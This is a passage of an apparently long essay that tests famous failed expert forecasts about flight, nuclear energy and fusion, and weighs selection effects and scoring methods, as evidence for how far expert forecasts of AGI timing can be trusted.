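By 1906 the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, though this doesn't show that Newcomb was ignoring well-known facts. According to American Heritage, they could stay up for half an hour by October 1905, but they remained unknown to the press and public and did not fly again until 1908.

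The date when events refuted Newcomb depends on which of his standards is applied. The flights of December 1903 were short and nearly straight, so they arguably didn't meet his 1901 standard of carrying a man from place to place at will. The 1905 machine, which could turn and fly in circles, did. For "long distances", a good candidate is Harry Atwood's 1911 flight from St. Louis to New York. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* criticized Newcomb's sentence that year, but also claimed that he had called the flying machine a mechanical absurdity, which leaves out his conditions. He was wrong even with those conditions, because nobody had discovered either a new force or a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, the kinds of discovery he had said were needed.

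Newcomb also doubted that flight would be useful, which is a separate forecast. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he still rejected the idea that flight would soon be important in commerce. Some specialists had similar doubts. According to a letter by Orville, quoted in the notes to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute, who knew the Wrights' work better than almost anyone, also thought people were greatly overestimating the uses of the flying machine.

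### The New York Times and its million years

In October 1903, after Langley's full-size machine failed on its first piloted launch, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a machine that really flew in "one million to ten million years". News Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) quotes this prediction and treats it as a serious underestimate of human ingenuity, since the Wrights flew nine weeks later.

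The source is from the time, but the figure of a million years is obviously a joke. The editorial writer added that inventors would also have to get rid of "such little drawbacks" as the relation between weight and strength in materials. Despite the sarcasm, the writer did think materials were too heavy for their strength, as Newcomb had argued in more detail two years earlier. But nobody can score the figure as an estimate, and a newspaper editorial is not an expert forecast.

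After Langley's second failure, in December, the *Times* was more straightforward. According to American Heritage, it urged him to stop wasting his time on flight because he could do far more for humanity in other ways. The Wrights flew nine days after that failure. The *Times* was wrong if it meant that flight was hopeless, but Langley's machine had failed twice, so the paper's advice to him was less foolish than its million-year forecast makes it sound.

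### What people working on flight believed

Kelvin and Newcomb were eminent scientists, but they were not trying to build aeroplanes. People who were trying tended to be more hopeful. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright opened his first letter to Chanute by saying that he had long been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man."

Chanute was an engineer, and the Wrights had studied his survey of earlier attempts, *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). When he introduced Wilbur to the Chicago engineers in 1901, he based his optimism on engines having become lighter. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but now some steam engines weighed only 10, and some petrol engines 12½ to 15. He said this gave "some hope" that people would eventually fly, at least for some limited purposes. He named no date and warned that inventors still had to solve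 the problem of stability.

In the same month, Newcomb told magazine readers that a machine carrying one man needed a new metal or a new force, while Wilbur told engineers that wings and engines were largely ready. Wilbur pointed to an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground and failed only because nobody could balance or steer it. Newcomb knew of Maxim's similar experiments, but he took Maxim's lack of follow-up as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable.

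Langley was optimistic enough to build a full-size machine for the US government. As far as we can infer a forecast from his work, he correctly expected that powered flight was possible but overestimated his own machine.

What specialists believed as a group is harder to know, because nobody surveyed them. The Wrights recalled a period of "high hope" between 1885 and 1900, followed by failures and deaths that led the public to class believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion. According to Dayton History Books, belief in flying machines in France was at its lowest point before Chanute gave a talk there about the Wrights. But the University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time* notes that Baden-Powell had revived the British society and that a new journal called *Flying* began publication in January 1901. Most likely, specialists generally thought flight was possible, disagreed about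 how to achieve it, and seldom committed to a date.

This doesn't fit the modern story that everyone thought flight was impossible. *A Legacy of Greatness*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that scientists and the public were nearly certain that humans could not fly, and supports this with a line from the *Washington Post* in 1897. But newspapers disagreed too. *A Dip Into the Future*, a newspaper piece from March 1901, took it for granted that flying machines would exist one day.

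A serious objection to using the specialists' hopes against Newcomb is that we pay attention to the Wrights because we know they succeeded. Someone looking for expert advice in 1901 might have consulted Maxim, who had given up, or Langley, whose machine was going to fail. Chanute could see that the brothers' gliding results were the best so far, but even he couldn't know that they would have a powered machine two years later. A fair comparison has to include everyone who worked on flight.

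Many of those people were hopeful much too early. French enthusiasts founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flight in 1863, and any member who expected quick success would have been wrong by about forty years. Anyone who thought in 1885 that flight was near was eighteen years too early. Specialists kept making this kind of mistake even after the Wrights had flown. In a letter of January 1908, Wilbur wrote that three leading figures in French aviation, Ernest Archdeacon, Alberto Santos-Dumont and Ferdinand Ferber, had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and that over the next two years they had to revise their forecasts repeatedly.

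So the specialists were better than the eminent outsiders at judging whether flight was possible, but the record gives little reason to think they were good at predicting when it would come. Wilbur was too pessimistic in 1901, while the hopes of the 1880s and the French three-month forecast were too optimistic.

### Which statements survive

The table applies the five questions to each of the well-known statements.

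| Statement | Source from the time? | Sincere forecast? | What the speaker doubted | Relevant expertise? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright: men will not fly for fifty years (1901) | No; later recollections, with different numbers | Probably a moment of discouragement | Flight by anyone within about fifty years | Yes, among the best in the world | He flew in December 1903 |
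| Kelvin: no "molecule of faith" (1896) | Yes, a letter | Yes, but with no date or probability | Winged flight, and the trials he had heard of | Partly; a great physicist who did not work on aircraft | Most of those trials failed; the Wrights flew seven years later |
| Kelvin: flying machines are "impossible" (supposedly 1895) | None traced | Unknown | Heavier-than-air flight | As above | No reliable statement to score |
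| Newcomb: carrying one man needs a new metal or force (1901) | Yes, a signed article | Yes, with detailed reasons | A machine carrying a man at will, using known materials and forces | Partly; strong in mechanics, weak on recent experiments | False by 1905 at the latest |
| Newcomb: no practicable long-distance machine from known means (1906 book) | Yes, though he reused earlier articles | Yes, and very confident | Practicable long-distance flight without new discoveries | As above | False by 1911 at the latest |
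| *New York Times*: one to ten million years (1903) | Yes, an editorial | No, the number was a joke | A machine that would "really fly" | None shown | The Wrights flew nine weeks later |

Newcomb's two statements still count as clear failures by an eminent scientist, who published them under his own name, gave reasons, and was very confident. Kelvin's letter is a weaker example, a sincere expression of disbelief that turned out to be wrong. The "impossible" quotation should be dropped unless someone finds a source for it. The *Times* editorial is evidence of how some journalists felt about Langley, but not of how experts forecast.

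Wilbur Wright's remark is the hardest to classify. He probably did say something like it, and it shows that a person very close to a breakthrough can feel that it is far away, which supports Yudkowsky's point about how a problem feels from the inside. But it isn't a considered forecast, and Wilbur's public speech a few weeks later gave a very different impression. Newcomb is a better aviation example of a confident expert forecast that failed, though he was an outsider to the field he was judging.

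## Checking how confident the experts were: nuclear energy

Simon Newcomb made it clear how sure he was. Ord and Yudkowsky's other main examples come from nuclear physics, where the experts' confidence is harder to judge because they may not have said what they really thought.

By 1938, scientists had debated for decades whether the energy inside atoms could be used (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). That December, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called *fission*. Fission releases about 200 million electron volts per nucleus, while even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. If fission also released neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei, the process could sustain itself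 in a *chain reaction*, which both reactors and atomic bombs depend on. In January 1939 nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons.

### Fermi's ten percent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, thought that fission probably released neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep any such finding from the Nazis. Around the beginning of February 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, who had recently moved there from Rome. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten percent. As *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes the exchange, Rabi objected that ten percent "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of ...".

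The story comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow and a colleague edited from tapes he made around 1960. Judged by the same questions as the flight quotations, it is a late recollection of a private conversation, told by the man who turned out to be right. Fermi also gave no date. He was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible at all, so his answer is only indirect evidence about how well experts predict *when* a technology will arrive.

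Yudkowsky describes Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is right, but readers need a way to tell whether 90% was too high. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A chain reaction proved possible, so Fermi's score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

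Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to each of ten possibilities, and one of them comes true. The expert scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09. Someone who always says 50% averages 0.25 on the same ten questions, which is much worse.

| Probability given each time | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average over ten events, one of which happens |
|---|---|---|---|
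| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

So one bad score can't show that Fermi was badly calibrated. He may have been a good forecaster, since even a good forecaster's 10% events happen about one time in ten. Ten forecasts would not settle the question either. If an expert correctly gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more will happen. Scores also make it hard to tell a cautious sceptic from a dogmatic one. Someone who called all ten events impossible would average 0.10, almost the same as the expert who said 10%.

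A better test of Fermi's estimate is what other physicists thought on the same evidence. Szilard expected neutrons because a heavy nucleus has more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two fragments would start with too many. According to Badash and colleagues, John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook on 26 January that neutrons from fission, if there were any, could make a self-sustaining reaction possible. In California, Robert Oppenheimer first claimed to prove that fission couldn't happen. Hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was suggesting that neutrons should come out too. But Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, thought that the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction. Fermi was more sceptical than some of the best people in his field, and Szilard's argument suggests that 10% was too low, but he was not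 ignoring a consensus.

Fermi is also a poor example of stubborn pessimism, because he tested the idea he had given a 10% chance and changed his mind within weeks. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, he reconsidered after Rabi's reply. Badash and colleagues date the change to March, after experiments at Columbia, including one he had set up himself, had detected the neutrons. On 2 December 1942, his team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction.

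Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that useful power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away. This would be much closer to a timeline forecast, but Yudkowsky writes that he didn't keep the citation. Until someone finds it, the remark is no better as evidence than the "impossible" attributed to Lord Kelvin.

### What readers hear in "remote"

Aird believes that when an expert calls something a "remote possibility", the vast majority of people will take it to mean a chance far below 10%, though this is his impression and not a measured result. One commenter on his post argued that a sound estimate in misleading words is hardly better for the audience than a bad estimate. If experts who privately think there is a 10% chance of AGI tend to call it "remote", the public can't learn from them whether AGI is close. The commenter's example was the AI researcher Andrew Ng,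 who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commenter also doubted that experts who talk like this would give a figure anywhere near 10% if asked.

Aird accepted much of this but thought it still mattered whether the wording or the estimate was at fault. Bad wording is easy to correct, since Rabi got a number from Fermi by asking one question. Asking for a number doesn't improve a bad estimate, and may make it more harmful if people fixate on a precise but wrong figure.

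The problem affects some AI forecasts much more than others. The members of the LEAP panel gave probabilities, so nobody has to guess what they meant by "unlikely". Experts in interviews and opinion pieces often give no number, and many of the quotations on lists of failed predictions don't include one either. Fermi's story is a good reason to ask such experts for a probability, but only a weak reason to distrust their answer.

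Rabi's reply was about how to act on a probability, not whether it was correct. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions. People can likewise accept the LEAP experts' roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and disagree about how to act on it.

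### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist and head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, spoke about atomic power to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. His exact words are uncertain. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces the London *Times* report, in which he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in the Ashburton Guardian two days after the speech, is just as sweeping. But Badash and colleagues quote a version in which Rutherford limited his remark to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

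With that limit, he was right. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If the machine gave each proton a million electron volts, it used roughly six million times as much energy as the splits released. The discovery of fission changed this, because one neutron could start a process that supplied its own neutrons. Nuclear energy therefore did need a new discovery. Newcomb had also allowed for new discoveries, but the Wrights flew without the kind he said they would need.

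Rutherford also made a real forecast that failed, and the limit doesn't excuse it. A footnote in Szilard's memoir, citing a 1939 biography, quotes him as believing that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. Yet in a lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a cheap way to produce them in quantity, which fission turned out to be.

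Other scientists were divided. When the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's speech, three, including Rabi, agreed with him. The physicist H. H. Sheldon refused to believe that the discovery of new principles was over, and Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, grew more doubtful, and said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Badash and colleagues point out that even the optimists were mostly counting on improvements to known processes. Hardly anyone had considered that a heavy nucleus might break into large pieces. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested this possibility in 1934, but physicists paid little attention. When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr said they had all been fools.

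### Was Rutherford hiding something?

Rutherford may not have believed what he told the public. The historian of science John G. Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, suggests that Rutherford's later dismissals of atomic energy were "a quite deliberate policy", meant to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Ord mentions a 2011 paper by Jenkin in a footnote, but misspells his name as "Jenkins".

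There is some evidence for this. Around 1930 Rutherford privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. In 1916 he had said publicly that he hoped nobody would discover how to release the energy in atoms until people had learned to live in peace.

But Rutherford was also dismissive in private. He told an old friend that he slept soundly at night, and that if such a release of energy were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as Earth. He also told a lecture audience in 1936 that slow neutrons were the promising route, which he would hardly have done if he were trying to hide the danger. Badash and colleagues think he was probably just irritated by wild speculation. That explanation fits this evidence better, although his hint to Hankey suggests he was less certain than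 he sounded.

Ord thinks his point holds even if Jenkin is right, because the public still couldn't trust a leading authority's confident statements. Aird would limit that conclusion to cases where an expert could plausibly want to draw attention away from something dangerous. This could apply to AI, since a researcher who thought AGI was close might not want to encourage a race to build it. But company leaders have a reason to exaggerate how close AGI is, because they have investors to persuade.

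### A forecast that changes the outcome

Ord writes that Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech. Szilard doesn't give a day in his own account, in *Reminiscences*. He read a newspaper report of the speech around the time of the meeting, and it set him thinking as he walked around London. While he was crossing Southampton Row, it occurred to him that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. Badash and colleagues write that Szilard first went to Cambridge and proposed a chain reaction using charged particles. Rutherford knew how inefficient this would be and was so annoyed that Szilard later spoke of being thrown out of his office. Badash and colleagues think this reception may have turned Szilard's thoughts to neutrons, in which case the idea came later than the morning after the speech.

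Szilard also had only part of the answer, because he didn't know which element would work. He first considered beryllium, which looked promising because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In late December 1938, having failed to make the process work, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann made their discovery that same month, and when Szilard heard of it he cabled London to disregard his letter. He had been the most determined believer in chain reactions, so his giving up at that point is better support than Fermi's ten percent for Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can look distant even to the people closest to it.

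Still, Rutherford's dismissal prompted Szilard to look for a way to prove him wrong, and Ord calls the prediction partly self-defeating. Aird thought this made the failure less striking, because the discovery was not about to happen anyway. A commenter replied that it made the example stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his speech to inspire the idea that refuted it, which shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter added that if confident dismissals regularly provoked people into succeeding, experts' forecasts would be worst where they were most confident. Aird partly agreed, but expected this effect to be small compared with ordinary errors and a weak tendency for experts to be right.

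Which side is right depends on what the example is used for. A government that relies on an expert's public forecast will be unprepared if the forecast fails for whatever reason. Someone who wants to know how well the expert understood the field should make some allowance for an effect the expert couldn't foresee.

In this case, though, Rutherford's speech probably did little to make his forecast fail. Hahn and Strassmann were following up earlier neutron experiments by Fermi's group, not Szilard's idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had said in 1934 that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more of them would be enough. Once fission was known, several physicists quickly thought of a chain reaction. Szilard helped design the first reactors and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but Badash and colleagues think an American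 bomb project was likely even without the letter.

AI forecasts can provoke people into trying to disprove them too. Demis Hassabis was in the room when Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name something AI couldn't do within two years. Yudkowsky writes that the panellists knew Hassabis would have DeepMind attempt anything they named that wasn't far enough out of reach. This is a good reason to be careful with forecasts about a particular test, but it matters less for AGI as a whole because the leading companies are already trying to build it.

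### Who knew about the bomb

Yudkowsky also cites the public's surprise in August 1945, when most people learned from the headlines about Hiroshima that atomic weapons existed. He thinks that while Fermi's reactor was running in a Chicago squash court, anyone outside the project probably still felt nuclear energy was fifty years away.

The possibility of a bomb was public knowledge in 1939. That spring, American physicists argued openly about whether one would work, and William Laurence wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, could destroy New York City. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person could have known that year that such weapons were conceivable. American physicists did not effectively censor themselves until mid-1940. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the US Office of Censorship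 asked editors in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy or fission.

After that, the secret was how far the work had progressed. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but most didn't know its purpose. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones.

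The secrecy was also far from perfect. Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites an official history that counts more than 1,500 leaks to unauthorised people. In 1943 several clergymen in the American South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a Cleveland newspaper article from March 1944 that described the secret town of Los Alamos and named Oppenheimer as its scientific head. The reporter passed on rumours about chemical weapons, explosives and a beam that stopped aircraft engines, but did not mention an atomic bomb. Wellerstein thinks that the project stayed hidden partly through luck, and that the Soviets and a few others did work out what it was. According to History News Network,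 he has also called the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon something of an "open secret" in Washington.

The public's surprise in 1945 is very weak evidence about expert judgement, because most of the people who were surprised were not experts and had made no forecast. Aird knows of no clear evidence about whether people outside the projects thought that atomic weapons were decades away, and Yudkowsky's claim that they "probably" did is a guess.

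Physicists' expectations in 1939, before the secrecy, are much better evidence. Physicists could then read nearly all the relevant research, yet most thought a bomb was a long-term project, perhaps one for the next generation, when the first bombs were only six years away. George Thomson, a physicist in London, gave nuclear power an even chance but thought an explosive far less likely. In April 1939, Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, because it would take "the entire efforts of a country".

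Badash and colleagues give a technical reason for the error. Physicists thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, until Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in spring 1940 that a few kilograms would be enough. Bohr was nearly right about the effort, since the project cost two billion dollars and grew to the size of the American car industry. But he wrongly assumed that no country would pay for it.

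### How much outsiders can see in AI

Aird argued in 2020 that the atomic bomb was a poor guide to AI because AI research was comparatively open, perhaps worryingly so, and led by non-military companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that OpenAI was already becoming less open, and said the comparison should depend on how open research would be when the most dramatic advances towards AGI began. He expected it to be closed by then, so that only insiders would have warning, apart from leaks and spies, unless progress was slow enough for outsiders to follow by extrapolating trends. Aird answered that in that case the comparison with the bomb would apply only after AI research had become closed.

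By late 2026 the leading laboratories have moved some way towards what Kokotajlo expected. They sell access to very capable models, and the best models that anyone can download are only some months behind. But they also have stronger unreleased models, and they publish little about how they train their best systems. Unlike the Manhattan Project, they are open about what they are trying to build, so outsiders mainly lack information about recent progress. An academic who names too late a year for AGI may have reasoned well from the published evidence, but anyone who relied on that forecast would still be unprepared.

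## Allowing for how the examples were chosen

Some of the famous failures hold up, such as Newcomb's forecast about flight and Rutherford's about the commercial value of atomic energy. Even if all of Ord's and Yudkowsky's other examples had held up too, anyone drawing conclusions about experts in general would still have to ask how Ord and Yudkowsky chose them.

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky found their examples in one of three ways. They may have looked for old forecasts that supported a point they wanted to make. They may have already known of such forecasts from earlier searches by themselves or others. Or they may have known many old forecasts and mentioned the ones that supported their point. Each of these would produce a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when people choose examples based on how the forecasts turned out. Aird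 adds that he is calling the sample biased, not Ord or Yudkowsky.

### What a search for failures can show

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither.

Aird applies this idea in a footnote. He describes the evidence as people looking for experts' mistakes and finding four. He thinks they would be almost as likely to find four if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. He doesn't work through an example, but some invented numbers show why he has a point.

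Suppose experts have made 1,000 technology forecasts, each with the same independent chance of failing badly, and a diligent searcher will find every failure. If 1% of forecasts fail badly, there should be about ten failures, and the probability of at least four is 0.99. If 50% fail badly, there should be about 500, and the probability of at least four is almost exactly 1. Finding at least four failures therefore favors the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 50.3%.

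Now suppose someone draws four forecasts at random and all four turn out to be bad failures. With a 1% failure rate, the probability of this is 0.01⁴, or 0.00000001. With a 50% failure rate, it is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, about six million times as high. The same four stories would then be overwhelming evidence that experts often fail.

| Share of forecasts that fail badly | Chance that a search of 1,000 turns up at least four failures | Chance that four random forecasts all fail |
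|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | Almost 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | Almost 1 | 1 in 16 |

As the top row shows, a successful search can be informative. Finding four failures among 1,000 forecasts is about fifty times as likely if 1% fail as if 0.1% do, so it is good evidence that experts are not almost infallible. But this depends on the number of forecasts. If experts had made 100,000, even a failure rate of 0.1% would leave about a hundred failures to find. Nobody knows the real number. It would help to know how many forecasts a writer checked before finding four failures, since four out of eight would be alarming, unlike four out of several thousand, but people who compile such lists seldom keep count.

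The four cases that Aird examined are also not independent. Three of them concern nuclear energy, and the same fact, that uranium can sustain a chain reaction, decided all three. Even if someone had drawn the cases at random, counting them as two draws, one for flight and one for nuclear energy, would be fairer and would reduce the likelihood ratio from about six million to 2,500.

Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all use cases from this small set. He thinks they probably influenced one another. He also suggests that clear failures by relevant experts may be hard to find, though he says he hasn't searched for them. Newcomb's forecast is weak evidence against this second explanation, because it isn't one of the four but is a clearer failure than Wilbur Wright's remark or Fermi's ten percent. So copying seems a better explanation for the overlap than a shortage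 of clear failures.

### Replies to Aird

One sound case is enough to show that experts can be badly wrong, however it was chosen. Aird's objection matters only when someone uses the cases to show how well experts usually forecast.

In the comments on Aird's post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that hand-picked cases can sometimes show more than this. If only about 100 technological advances have been important enough to count, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, there is at least a 2% chance that another such advance will catch almost the whole world by complete surprise. He thought both might even be in the top 20, which would raise the figure to 10%.

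This works because the set is small. Even if someone picks the two most surprising advances out of 100, those two are still 2% of the set. Aird called this a good point that he hadn't considered. He added that it is about the most important technologies rather than technology forecasts in general, though he, Ord and Yudkowsky mainly care about the most important ones.

The 2% is better treated as a rough estimate than as a strict minimum. If each advance had only a 1% chance of being a surprise, a list of 100 would still include two or more surprises about a quarter of the time. Calling either case a "complete surprise" is also too strong, since many specialists had hopes for flight and physicists discussed atomic bombs openly in 1939. Anyone listing the 100 most important advances may also favour surprising ones because they make better stories.

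Even with these reservations, Kokotajlo's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the chance of a major surprise is negligible. But two cases in 100 don't support Yudkowsky's "very often", and we can't estimate how often experts' dismissals are wrong from a set that includes only technologies that arrived.

Another commenter objected to Aird's remark that four cases are a very small sample, using an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything* in which the reader has to guess the average weight of a jelly baby in grams. Someone with no feeling for grams might not know whether to say 0.1 grams or 1,000, so weighing one sweet rules out most of the possible answers. The commenter said that finding experts who confidently called something very distant when it was only days or months away likewise greatly narrows down which theories make sense.

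The commenter is right about small samples, and Aird edited his post to put more weight on how the cases were chosen than on how few there were. But Hubbard's sweet is drawn from the packet at random. If someone had picked out the heaviest one, its weight would show how heavy a jelly baby can be, and the average could be much lower. Similarly, the famous failures show how large an expert's error can be, but not how large a typical error is. They are still useful to someone who had assumed that an expert's "fifty years" must mean at least twenty.

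### The list of forecasts that came too early

It is just as easy to compile a list of experts who expected a technology too soon. Fusion power, which comes from joining light nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones, is a well-documented example. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported his prediction that people would be generating useful electricity from fusion by 1975. Some scientists there thought him highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

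Bhabha was an eminent physicist who made this forecast sincerely and in public. According to Time's *Monster Conference* (1958), he stood by his date at the second Geneva conference three years later. The outcome is also clear if the standard is electricity. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) finds that no device yet combines the performance, duration and repeatability that a power station needs, and that demonstration machines are planned for the 2030s and early 2040s. He was therefore at least fifty years too early.

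Bhabha's original wording was a little more cautious. According to an International Atomic Energy Agency anniversary booklet (IAEA 2008), he said that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. A later speaker, in remarks published by the IAEA, called this true "in some sense" because experimental machines had confined hot fuel and produced neutrons within twenty years, but few forecasts would fail by a standard that loose.

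Bhabha pointed out that no known science ruled out controlled fusion, and he relied on a past success, Fermi's first reactor, which was less than fifteen years old. Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, explained in *Peaceful Uses of Fusion* (1958) why the reactor was a poor guide. Operators can control a fission reaction by slowing and absorbing the neutrons that carry it, and because some neutrons are released late, the power rises slowly. Fusion fuel has to be extremely hot, and once it ignites, its own heat makes it burn faster. It releases energy slowly only at very low density, and then a machine has to confine the thin, hot gas without letting its heat escape to the walls. The first reactor had taken only one year of intensive work to build, but Teller thought that controlled fusion was a much harder problem.

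Fusion insiders were also too optimistic, which matters because a critic could dismiss Bhabha as an outsider, like Newcomb. He did not work on the largest fusion programmes, which were secret. In his closing summary of the 1958 conference, the British physicist John Cockcroft reported that his colleague Peter Thonemann thought it might well take ten years to reach break-even, when fusion produces as much energy as the machine puts in. It would then take at least ten more years to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. Cockcroft agreed with this timetable and presented it as sober. Even on a generous definition, break-even took until December 2022, when an American experiment released more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the target.

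Dates for fusion power are still slipping. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion, a fusion company worth $15.5 billion, has begun to hedge about when it will sell electricity.

Machine translation is another example. In January 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, said machine translation might well be a reality in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

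Flying cars are a more popular example but a weaker one. According to American Heritage, millions of Americans expected for nearly half a century that the aeroplane, and later the helicopter, would become a family vehicle like the car. One writer called the aeroplane the "horseless carriage of the next generation" in 1897, before anyone had built a working one. Most of this enthusiasm came from magazines and the public, so it is weak evidence of what experts believed, although in 1942 the helicopter designer Igor Sikorsky did describe a future in which people would summon a passing helicopter by pressing a button.

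The earlier calculation also applies to this list. Fusion and machine translation show that experts can expect a technology decades too soon, but someone looking for such cases would probably find a few whether the mistake was rare or common.

### Which forecasts people remember

People repeat failed forecasts more often than successful ones, so even someone with no argument to make would come across an unrepresentative set. Jacquinot (2009), in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*, complains that Charles Seife's history of fusion, *Sun in a Bottle*, follows controversies around a few isolated individuals and neglects the wider field. He contrasts Bhabha's forecast of twenty years with Teller's warning in 1958 that fusion might not be economic before the end of the century. Jacquinot is a fusion scientist and has reason to defend his colleagues, but Time also reported that nearly all the scientists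 at the conference thought practical fusion power was many years off. Teller's forecast was right, but it was easier to get right because he named only a date before which success was unlikely.

If writers prefer to quote failed forecasts, their readers can greatly overestimate how often experts are wrong. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 forecasts fail, and that writers quote 40% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. They will quote 20 failures and 19 successes. A reader who knows only the quoted forecasts will think that experts are wrong about half the time, when the true figure is 5%.

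People also tend to forget forecasts about technologies that never came into use. At the 1958 conference, Gerald Johnson of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California suggested exploding hydrogen bombs in deep oil shale. He estimated that one $5 million explosion could free 25 million barrels of oil. Nobody produces oil this way, so people have little reason to remember the forecast, and lists of failed predictions seldom mention it. Someone who had correctly called the idea impractical would be even less likely to appear on a list of great predictions. Fusion is an exception because people are still working on it and still remember the old promises.

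Retelling can also turn a good forecast into a bad one. According to the foreword to the IAEA booklet, Teller predicted that fusion energy would be possible before the end of the century, and people at the time recognised this as unlikely. That is the reverse of his forecast, although a later page of the booklet correctly describes his timescale as longer than Cockcroft's. A reader who saw only the foreword would add Teller to the list of over-optimistic experts. The untraced "impossible" attributed to Lord Kelvin is probably another such error. These errors don't cancel out across a list of failures, because a retelling that made an expert look right would keep the expert off the list.

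### Choosing cases by a rule

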